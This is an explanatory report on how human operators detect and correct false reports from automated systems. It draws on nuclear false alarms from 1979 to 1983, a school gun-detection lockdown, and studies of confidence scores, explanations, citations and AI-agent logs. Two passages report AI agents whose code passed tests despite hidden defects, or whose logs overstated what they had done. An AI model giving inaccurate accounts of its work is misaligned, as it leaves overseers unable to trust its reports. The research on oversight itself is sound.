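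Explaining an error usually takes more knowledge than noticing it. The operator must understand how the system produces its reports, and the system must let the operator trace a report to its source. A review from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, describes a similar three-step model that Curry and Gai published in 1976. People go wrong at any of the steps when they misunderstand how the system works, or when their information is insufficient or inaccurate.

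Correction depends on how much of the response people can still undo and whether they have kept the skills to take over. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote that automation leaves operators with two general kinds of task, monitoring and taking over. Someone who has spent months only monitoring may recognise an error but still be slow to correct it.

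People don't always take the steps in order. In two American missile-warning alarms, officers knew the reports were false long before anyone could explain why. Declassified memos record both cases almost minute by minute, which is rare for false alarms.

### Simulated missiles on a live screen, 1979

Early on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US–Canadian missile-warning command, showed a mass attack. The missiles came from a test scenario that had somehow reached the live display. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, wrote an account of the incident for President Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm*. Brown wrote that the display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, and that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell they were spurious. This is unsurprising, since a test scenario is meant to resemble an attack.

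The sensor data contradicted the attack report from NORAD's computers. The satellites that detect the heat of missile engines were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars had picked up no missiles. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers, and the Pentagon's command centre received critical sensor data directly as well as through NORAD's computers. Officials at both noticed the contradiction within a minute, and NORAD's staff noticed it at about the same time. Less than six minutes after the first alarm, an emergency conference concluded that there was no attack. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps because it counts up to a different decision.

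The other command posts' screens could not help operators find out that the warning was false, because they showed output from the same computer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, describes the same attack appearing simultaneously at SAC and the Pentagon. If an officer had telephoned a colleague at another post to ask whether he could see the missiles too, the colleague would have said yes.

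Later versions of the story are more dramatic than Brown's. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, told his colleague Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, that Odom woke him at three in the morning to report about 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning the president when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) repeats this and adds that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs.

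Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces, though he acknowledged that air-defence fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off. He gave this account within two weeks of the alarm, but he had an interest in making the system look sound, and he ended with points to stress if Congress or the press asked questions. The accounts differ on how close the country came to retaliating, but Brown and Brzezinski agree that the absence of any launch on the other warning systems showed that the alarm was false.

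The simulated attack came from software that was testing NORAD's computers, and nobody could say how it had reached the live display. The National Security Archive therefore calls it a distortion to say, as newspapers did, that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. In March 1980 Hartinger, NORAD's commander, wrote that tests had failed to reproduce the fault and that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both.

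Brown had assured Carter that the incident could not recur, because staff could no longer connect the test computer to the main system without advance warning. The Department of Defense's *NORAD Events* (1980), a memo from that March, describes two more cases, on consecutive days, of test data entering the system as real data. Staff recognised the first as test data at once, because it happened during a planned radar check that a general was monitoring at NORAD.

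### A faulty chip, 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Hart and Goldwater investigated the incident for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, where the staff had no sign of any launch, but SAC still sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles. *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, reports that the first missiles appeared on the Pentagon's screen 12 minutes after the first ones appeared on SAC's. The Pentagon's screen then showed 220 land-based missiles, all of which had supposedly already landed.

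According to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers didn't develop as they would in a real attack, and the command posts were receiving different reports.

The fault was in the equipment that turned NORAD's results into messages. To test its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A failing chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. Most of the false counts in Brown's memo, such as 200, 220 and 2,020, contain only 2s and 0s. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed the false attack. Its staff could therefore contradict SAC's screen, but they could not see what their equipment was sending. NORAD later gave them a display of the outgoing messages.

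Displays that share a computer can all show the same false report, as the screens did in 1979, so their agreement is weak evidence that the report is true. If they disagree about something they should all show, at least one must be wrong. Such a disagreement helped to expose the fault in 1980.

Correcting the error took longer than noticing it. The Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference to make sure everybody knew there was no threat, but the conference also prompted Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for launch. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander confirmed that nothing was wrong, and it stayed in the air for several hours. SAC ended its alert 33 minutes after the first false display.

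The search for an explanation then produced another false alarm. On 6 June, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to reproduce the error and find its source. The error recurred, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Engineers had installed a program to catch a repeat, but it did not immediately recognise the error, and the officers were better at recognising it. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (White House, 1980) describes the data as almost identical to those of 3 June. This time officials dealt with them without the higher-level conference, and SAC's alert lasted 17 minutes.

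Investigators concluded that the chip was the cause. But according to the National Security Archive, Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had not been able to make the suspected circuit fail again.

Hart and Goldwater thought the controllers had recognised the false data well, but they asked whether the same people could have handled a real attack if stray data had preceded it. They had noticed some confusion after the command posts rejected the warnings, while staff searched for the source. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms could lead people to ignore a real warning. SAC changed its procedure as a result. Its duty officer used to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack, but under most conditions he now had to compare NORAD's report with data directly from the sensors first.

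### Petrov's judgement, 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a Soviet warning centre, when a computer reported an American missile launch. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 27* gives a total of five missiles and says that the first warning had the system's highest confidence level. Another account in the same database mentions one missile at first. Accounts also differ on whether Petrov told his superiors about the alert. The evidence is much weaker than for the American cases because it consists largely of retellings and what Petrov said years later.

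In these accounts, Petrov doubted the alert mainly because it reported only a handful of missiles, and an American first strike would have needed hundreds to prevent the Soviet Union from retaliating. He also knew that the satellite system was new and that its makers had rushed it into use. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* adds that the system used a different method from the American satellites to spot launches. The satellites are usually thought to have mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches, but Petrov didn't need to know this to doubt the report. The alert's high confidence level should not have swayed him much, because it came from the system whose reliability was in question.

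Some invented numbers illustrate Petrov's reasoning. Suppose one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. The small number is then 50 times more likely in a false alarm than in a real attack, so he should divide his odds of an attack by 50.

A plausibility check like this works only if the error looks odd. It exposed the error in 1980, when the Pentagon's screen showed that 220 missiles had landed but nobody had noticed any impacts. The 1979 scenario would have passed, because it showed the kind of massive attack that everyone expected, and only the sensors contradicted it. The check can also make a real event seem false if it takes an unusual form, such as an attack with a few missiles aimed at the country's leaders.

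### What a second source is worth

In the earlier worked example, the odds of an event were 1 to 9,999 before any alarm, and an alarm had a likelihood ratio of 99 (its hit rate divided by its false-alarm rate). Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence:

odds after two reports = prior odds × L₁ × L₂

The first alarm raises the odds to about 1 to 101, a chance of about 1 per cent. If a second, independent source of equal quality also reports an event, the odds rise to about 99 to 101, a chance of almost 50 per cent.

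L₂ is 99 only if the second source's errors are independent of the first's. If the second source still confirms 99 per cent of real events but repeats the first's false alarm with probability s, L₂ is 0.99/s.

| Chance that the second source repeats a false alarm | L₂ | Chance of a real event after two positive reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 99 | 49.5% |
| 10% | 9.9 | 8.9% |
| 50% | 1.98 | 1.9% |
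| 99% (nearly the same data and method) | 1 | 1.0% |

It matters a great deal whether the second source is independent of the first. Even if the second source repeats only one false alarm in ten, a report that it confirms is still false nine times in ten. In the bottom row, the second report adds no information, and a person who treats it as confirmation will be far too sure that the first report is true.

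If an independent second source finds nothing, the odds fall by a factor of 99 and return to 1 to 9,999, where they were before the alarm. This is roughly what happened in 1979 and 1980, except that the officers had two sets of sensors that detected nothing. Hart and Goldwater call the arrangement "dual phenomenology", because satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine and radars track the missile as a solid object. A natural source of heat that resembles a launch should not produce a moving object on radar. The command posts often needed such a check. Between January 1979 and June 1980, they held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America, and none of the detections was an attack.

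A sensor that reports nothing is useful evidence only if it is working. Brown told Carter that the satellites and radars had been operating normally in 1979. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine-launched missiles could destroy many ground-based sensors early in a war, so an officer should worry if a radar stops reporting after others have reported missiles.

An independent check can also mislead an operator if a real event happens to coincide with the false alarm. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argued that the false alarms could have had more dangerous outcomes if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time. The sensors would then have shown real launches, which an officer might have mistaken for confirmation of an attack. In March 1980, Soviet forces did fire four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and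 the apparent path of one led to a separate threat assessment conference.

Checking the same data again can expose a mistake in how a person or program interpreted it. Buckley's video was enough because the recording was accurate and only the software had gone wrong. If the picture had been misleading, she would have needed to ring the neighbour.

### A clarinet in Florida

A system that searches live camera footage for guns flagged a student carrying a clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The school entered a "code red" lockdown and the police responded (Jacobs, *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*).

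ZeroEyes, the system's maker, has analysts at its monitoring centre check the footage when its software appears to detect a weapon. They notify the school or the police only if they confirm the alert. In this case, their review did not prevent the lockdown.

A human reviewer is a partly independent check. People and image-recognition software make different mistakes, so an analyst should easily reject an alert in which the software has mistaken an umbrella for a rifle. But the analyst sees the same footage, from the same angle and distance, so if the picture really looks like a student with a gun, both are likely to be wrong. That may have happened here. The principal, Melissa Laudani, told parents that there had been no threat but asked them to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon at school, which suggests that the student held the clarinet like a weapon.

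A source outside the footage, such as a teacher in the corridor, a second camera or a timetable showing a band rehearsal, would have been more independent. But asking the school takes time, and people could die during the delay if the gun is real. Passing on every doubtful picture may therefore be a reasonable policy for an analyst, just as a heart monitor can be well set even if most of its alarms are false. Under that policy, the school should take a confirmed alert to mean that the object could be a gun, not that two sources agree it is one. If analysts confirmed half of the software's false alerts, their approval would raise a 1 per cent chance of a gun to only about 2 per cent, as in the third row of the table.

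Nobody outside ZeroEyes can tell how many false alerts its analysts confirm. Jacobs writes that the company has published little about its accuracy or false-positive rate. The school district pays $250,000 for the service and declined to say whether the service has ever stopped a real threat. One lockdown shows that the review can fail, but the public doesn't see the false alerts that analysts correctly reject, because those never reach the schools.

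### Checks that could not have exposed the error

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) followed, step by step, the checks that 36 people made while completing programming tasks with an AI coding agent, a program that writes and edits code on request. The agent's code passed a set of automatic tests although it contained a mistake, so the false report was a reassurance rather than an alarm. The experiment didn't involve live monitoring, but the participants, like an operator with a false alarm, had to find evidence against a report that looked convincing.

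Each participant did six short tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, visibly failed the tests in another, and in the third had a "silent" defect that the tests did not catch. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. Of the 72 tasks with silent defects, 71 produced usable results, and participants fixed the defect in 28 of those (39 per cent).

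One task shows why so many checks failed. The code had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Participants could rerun the example they had been given or ask the agent to check its own work, but neither would necessarily expose the mistake. Testing a cancelled charge would be more thoughtful, since the task also covered cancellations, but it would miss the mistake because the code handled those correctly. A test with a $50 charge and a $50 refund would expose it, because the balance should be zero and the faulty code would give $50.

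Dissanayake and colleagues call checks like rerunning the example "generic". Such a check gives the same result whether the report is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and a person who runs it ten times learns nothing new. To prove a report wrong, the person needs a check that would come out differently if the report were false. In 1979, telephoning another command post would have been a generic check, while looking at the satellite data showed that the attack was not real.

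The table shows how far participants got in the 71 tasks.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Added only generic checks | 23 |
| Checked a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Recognised the defect through a relevant check and fixed it | 26 |
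| Fixed it by inspecting and editing the code | 2 |

Participants did something beyond the supplied tests in 65 of the 71 tasks, so laziness explains little of their failure to fix the defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they never produced any evidence of it. In another five, they had the evidence on the screen but did not see what it meant, like some people in the life-support experiments. In only four did they recognize the defect and fail to correct it.

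Participants usually did not realise that their checks had been inadequate. After 79 per cent of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 for defects they caught and 3.5 for those they missed. These ratings reflected changes within a person more than differences between people, so a manager could learn something from a worker's report of checking less carefully than usual, but little from comparing one worker's rating with another's.

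Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. This doesn't prove that slower checking works better, because those who found a defect also had to fix it. Programming knowledge seemed to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39 per cent and beginners 17 per cent, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

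After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their three solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28 to 51 per cent. They were no more likely to run extra checks, but they recognised the defect in 54 per cent of tasks, up from 31 per cent. Learning that they had been wrong may have shown them what sort of mistake to look for, although practice could explain some of the improvement. The feedback did not make them noticeably less confident when they were wrong.

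The result also varied by task. Participants fixed 75 per cent of the defects in the refund task but only 8 per cent in another. The overall figure of 39 per cent therefore depends on which defects the researchers chose, and it can't be used to estimate how often programmers miss mistakes at work.

Participants seemed to be more careful after a visible failure, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the tests had failed in the task immediately before, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

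## Do confidence levels, explanations and citations help people reject false reports?

Designers often try to help people judge a report by adding a confidence level, an explanation or a source. In the earlier formula for when a check is worthwhile, w is the chance that the report is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, and k is the time and effort the check takes. A good confidence level gives the operator a better estimate of w. An explanation can show the operator where to look, which lowers k and may raise d. But either can also make a false report more convincing, so that the operator underestimates w and doesn't check.

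### Alarms with more than two levels

In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed a likelihood alarm, which has several thresholds and gives a different signal at each, such as "possible fault" and "fault". Their experiment had only four participants, and the extra levels helped them only when they were busy.

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (2014), Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk compared the two kinds of alarm in a simulated chemical plant with 44 students. The students calculated orders for chemicals while an alarm system checked 100 containers, 30 of which were faulty. They had to decide whether to repair each flagged container with no data other than the alarm. Every version of the alarm flagged 68 containers, but one used only red, another red and yellow, and a third red, amber and yellow. After the students had practised with feedback, the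 researchers told them how often each signal was correct.

| Version | Signal | Times shown | Share true | Times students acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm level | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two alarm levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three alarm levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with two levels than with one, and fewer still with three, because they made fewer needless repairs. They did not miss significantly fewer faults, because they ignored faults that the system had marked as unlikely. In the version with three levels, students acted on only one of the 34 yellow signals, although about six indicated real faults.

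Ignoring yellow was the right choice in this experiment, because participants lost the same number of points for a missed fault as for a needless repair. In a real plant, an operator should act on a signal that is true 18 per cent of the time if missing a fault is more than about 4.6 times as bad as a needless repair. Treating yellow as "all clear" would then be a serious mistake, made despite the system's warning.

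The third level seems to have helped by making students more decisive. Anyone who acted only on red would have made about 18 wrong decisions with either graded version, so under this scoring the amber signal added nothing useful. But if students chose at random among signals of the same colour, the figures in the table imply that they made about 36 wrong decisions with one level, 23 with two and 19 with three. With two levels, students still acted on almost a quarter of the yellow signals, most of which were false, whereas with three they acted on almost none.

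Wiczorek and colleagues recognised that a single alarm with a higher threshold might work just as well. Their laboratory later tested this and found that people missed the fewest faults with the stricter alarm. It missed more faults than the other alarms did, but people acted on practically every alarm it gave. The result matters to designers who set low thresholds to avoid misses, but it comes from a task in which 30 per cent of the containers were faulty and nobody could check whether an alarm was correct.

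Graded alarms can also help people focus their checks on the reports that most need them. In an earlier study, Wiczorek and Manzey gave 60 participants the same kind of task and let half of them open the raw data before deciding. Among those who could check, participants with an ordinary alarm checked 92 per cent of its alerts. Those with a two-level alarm checked 92 per cent of the yellow warnings but only 37 per cent of the red alarms, and they completed more of their other work without making more wrong decisions about the containers.

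This advantage has not appeared consistently. The students in the 2014 experiment completed no more orders with graded alarms than with ordinary ones. In a dissertation on cockpit traffic displays, Colcombe ran four experiments in which people did a tracking or memory task while watching for conflicts between aircraft. Lowering the alert's threshold produced more false alarms and worsened performance on the other task, and adding a level of likelihood did not restore that performance.

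### When a confidence score is worse than none

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often reports with that score are true. For example, 95% of the alarms that a calibrated system marks "95% certain" are true.

Suppose a system raises 1,000 alarms, of which 300 are true. A check takes one minute and always gives the right answer, while acting on a false alarm wastes ten minutes. Without confidence scores, the operator should check every alarm, because acting without checking wastes an average of seven minutes per alarm. If the system marks 200 of the alarms "95% certain", acting on those without checking appears to waste an average of only half a minute each, so the operator should skip the check.

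| | Score is calibrated | Only 60% of the marked alarms are true |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms among the 200 | 10 | 80 |
| Minutes saved by not checking | 200 | 200 |
| Minutes wasted on false alarms | 100 | 800 |
| Net result compared with no score | 100 minutes saved | 600 minutes lost |

The operator in the right-hand column followed a sensible rule and lost ten hours because the score was wrong. The loss would be greater if a wrong action could injure somebody. When checks are available, a score that is too low is usually less dangerous, since it mainly leads to unnecessary checks.

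Calibration alone doesn't make a confidence score useful. If 30% of alarms are true and the system marks every alarm "30% certain", the score is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone choose which alarms to believe.

A score can also lose its calibration when the system moves to a new site, even if its software stays the same. Suppose engineers calibrate the score on cases where one in ten is a real event, and it gives a particular alarm a 90 per cent chance of being true. The evidence has raised the odds of a real event from 1:9 to 9:1, which is a likelihood ratio of 81. At a site where only one case in 1,000 is a real event, the same evidence gives a probability of about 7.5 per cent. If the screen still shows 90 per cent, it will mislead the operator. Engineers can correct the score if they know the new base rate, but for rare events they may need years of records to measure it.

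### How people read confident wording

In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's ordinary explanations. Longer explanations increased their confidence further, although the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate.

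Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, tested expressions of doubt on 404 people who answered medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. People agreed less with the engine's answers and got more questions right when those answers included first-person phrases such as the one in the title. They seemed to follow fewer wrong answers, but still followed some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

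Both studies used written questions rather than alerts, and their participants had no other task. Expressions of doubt help only if they appear more often in wrong reports than in true ones. If a camera began every alert with "I'm not sure", its owner would probably learn to skip the phrase, as the students in Skitka's study learned to ignore the word "Verify".

### Heat maps on X-rays

An explanation could in principle reveal that a machine reached its conclusion for a bad reason. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 American hospital clinicians to judge from written cases and chest X-rays whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some clinicians saw only an AI model's predictions, and others also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray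 that most influenced the model.

The researchers made some of the predictions systematically wrong. For example, one biased model tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The heat maps for such predictions highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, which was a clue that something was wrong.

| | Change in accuracy from a baseline of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard AI, no heat map | +2.9 percentage points |
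| Standard AI with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased AI, no heat map | −11.3 |
| Biased AI with heat map | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered only 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model, and the difference was not statistically significant. The result is compatible with a useful benefit of up to about seven points, but also with some harm. Two-thirds of the clinicians did not know that AI models could be biased in this way, so they may not have known what an irrelevant highlight meant. A heat map shows which areas influenced the model's output, but the clinician still has to judge whether those areas support the diagnosis.

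### Written reasoning

Written reasoning might be easier to judge than a heat map. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 American radiologists were randomly assigned to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked alone, and the other three received advice from GPT-4, a model first released in 2023. Of these three, one group saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the third saw a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

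Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. Their accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than that of radiologists without AI and 7.2 points higher than that of radiologists who saw the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped them identify and correct the model's mistakes.

The results for wrong advice don't support that explanation very well. Radiologists followed about 30 per cent of the wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning. They followed 25 per cent of the wrong plain diagnoses when the brief accompanying explanation was correct, and 31 per cent when it was not. The reasoning therefore did little or nothing to help them reject false reports, although it made them somewhat more willing to accept correct ones. The model was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80 per cent of cases)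 than when it gave the plain diagnosis (75 per cent). The advantage of reasoning remained when the researchers adjusted for this difference statistically, but not when they looked only at cases where all three versions of the advice were equally right or equally wrong.

The list of five was clearly worse. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists still gave that diagnosis 63 to 80 per cent of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options can seem complete and so discourage people from considering anything else. A designer might expect the list to encourage doubt, because including alternatives makes it look cautious. But each format produced only four to seven wrong leading diagnoses, and these were not always for the same patients, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

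In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 physicians each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases, first alone, then with a model's list of ten diagnoses, and finally with the model's reasoning as well. When the list left out the correct disease, physicians rarely improved on their first answer, and seeing the reasoning did not help. This is weak evidence of harm, because the study counted unchanged answers together with worse ones, and physicians would not be expected to improve after reading a list without the right answer. The estimates are also extremely imprecise. Still, if the reasoning had exposed the error, some physicians should have then found the correct disease.

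### Citations

A citation points to evidence outside the machine's reasoning, so it should make checking easier. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians who work in dermatology. The physicians answered 16 written questions, a different task from live monitoring. They first answered each question alone. They then saw the answer from an AI assistant called CORA, with passages from guidelines or a textbook, and rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer. After that, they could change their answer.

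Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The next table covers the 219 decisions in which either the physician's first answer or CORA's was correct, but not both.

| | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right: physician adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA was wrong: physician kept the correct answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

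When a passage seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. They had already committed to that answer, and the experiment required them to judge every passage before they could change it. Most users of a real system would probably read the sources less carefully.

Physicians rated the citation support themselves after seeing CORA's answer, and it was not randomised, so it is uncertain whether stronger support made them switch. A physician who found the answer plausible might have read the passage more generously and also been readier to switch. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge this and propose an experiment that varies the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citation separately. They also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so their study can't show whether physicians would have resisted wrong answers better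 without citations.

The physicians had some reason to trust supported answers. Of the 144 answers in the left-hand column, CORA got 121 right, or 84 per cent. But it also got 50 of the 75 answers that no passage seemed to support right, or 67 per cent. Apparent support was therefore a fairly weak clue, and physicians relied on it heavily. Their final answer was correct in 64 per cent of all 219 decisions, compared with the 78 per cent they would have reached by always adopting CORA's answer. They accepted too many of its wrong answers because of citations and rejected too many correct ones because citations were missing.

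A passage can discuss the right disease and drug without establishing which answer is correct. Checking only whether the passage is relevant is what the previous section called a generic check, because a relevant passage can accompany a wrong answer as easily as a right one. Chanda and colleagues also cite an experiment in which citations increased people's trust in a language model's answers even when the researchers chose the citations at random.

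### A clearer record of an agent's work

Some AI agents use a web browser to complete tasks, such as comparing ticket prices, and leave a long record of their steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to make these records easier to check. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used an existing display that listed each step with summaries and screenshots, and they missed small but important errors. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the browser showed two. In the second study, the researchers tried three new ways of summarising the record. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, and they often accepted a wrong result because the process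 looked reasonable.

For the third study, the researchers built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant text and screenshots. Each participant checked four results with the old display and four with the new one, and half of the results were wrong. Participants who found an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old. Overall accuracy was 77 per cent with the new display and 73 per cent with the old, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not consider a meaningful difference.

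The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong results with each display. They were slightly more accurate with the new one only because they no longer rejected two correct results.

Their confidence also became a worse guide to whether they were right. With the old display, participants rated their confidence at 5.05 out of 7 when they accepted a correct result and 3.64 when they accepted a wrong one. With the new display, the ratings were 4.71 and 4.82. A manager who asked for a second opinion on low-confidence decisions would have caught some of the missed errors under the old display, but under the new one the ratings would have been little help in choosing which decisions to check. These figures come from a few dozen decisions by 12 people, so the study needs repeating.

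The display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's record listed as met, even if the record was wrong. This could explain the false confidence, because the ticks looked like the results of an inspection but added no independent evidence.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A common proposal is to make people record their own judgement before they see the machine's output, so that they can at least notice when the two differ. The radiologists in the mammography experiment described earlier saw the suggested rating beside the image, so it could influence their reading from the start.

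*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three designs meant to make people think before accepting an AI's advice. One required people to make an initial decision, another made them wait for the advice, and the third showed it only on request. In an experiment with 199 people, participants followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they were simply shown the advice and an explanation. But they rated the most effective designs least favorably. The designs also helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than those who don't, so the operators who most need help may benefit least.

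Answering before seeing a system's report might protect people against false reports but make them quicker to dismiss true ones, as suggested in the section on automation bias. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays using an AI tool. Radiologists who had to record a provisional answer first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also found its advice less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. These results support the suggestion, though the sample was small. Spitzer and colleagues also cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when given before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but hardly at all afterwards.

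Judging first is therefore most useful where accepting a false report does more harm than rejecting a true one. Even there it doesn't fully protect people, since the physicians who used CORA had all answered first.

The extra step of recording a judgement did not make Fogliato and colleagues' radiologists slower overall. But they had to examine each image anyway, and most people who receive alarms have other work. A nurse with two of the San Francisco beds described earlier would hear about 374 alarms a day. If recording a judgement took 30 seconds each time, it would add about three hours of work. A designer could reserve the step for alarms that lead to drastic action, such as shutting down an engine or locking down a school. For cameras, a simpler version would show the owner the clip before the description, though none of these experiments tested that.

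### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Studies of explanations have produced conflicting results. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 37 studies of people using AI to make sense of data. Explanations increased users' confidence in some studies and raised doubts in others. Some researchers found strong automation bias, while others found almost none. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute much of the conflict to poor descriptions of the tasks and of what the users already knew.

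The effort needed to check an answer explains much of the pattern. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. They varied how hard the mazes were and how hard the explanations were to use. Explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong answers when checking the answer with the explanation was much easier than solving the maze alone. They helped little when the maze was easy or when using the explanation took as much effort as solving the maze.

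A useful explanation lowers k or raises d in the formula. A highlighted path through a maze does both, because anyone can follow it and see whether it runs into a wall. The animated preview beside a Ring alert can do the same when the alert reports a bear but the animal is a raccoon. The heat maps and the model's reasoning gave doctors more to look at, but the doctors still had to work out the diagnosis themselves to know whether the model was right. The passages CORA cited were quick to read, but a physician who checked only whether they were relevant had little chance of exposing an error, so d stayed low.

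Designers can test an explanation by attaching it to reports they know to be false and measuring how many people reject them, and how quickly. They also need to include true reports, since people could reject more false ones just by becoming more suspicious of all reports. Asking users whether they like the explanation is a poor substitute. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study rated all three kinds of advice as about equally helpful, including the list whose mistakes they usually followed.

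An explanation helps people check only the evidence it includes. One participant who used Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' new display could verify individual facts but couldn't tell whether the agent had searched thoroughly. Others wondered whether it had overlooked better sources. A security guard would have the same problem with a well-illustrated report on one camera's footage if the decisive evidence were on another camera.

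## Does planting false reports on purpose keep people alert?

People who check reports from an accurate system rarely find a mistake. If the system is wrong once in 1,000 reports and a reviewer reads 200 a day, the reviewer will see about one error in a five-day week. An employer can plant errors, both to measure how many the reviewer catches and in the hope that finding errors more often will make the reviewer look harder. Airports have long done something similar by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of bags. The best experiments on whether this helps studied how people search pictures, not how they check machines.

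### Why people miss what they rarely see

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and American airport screeners, and others in which drivers were less likely to notice road hazards when hazards were rare.

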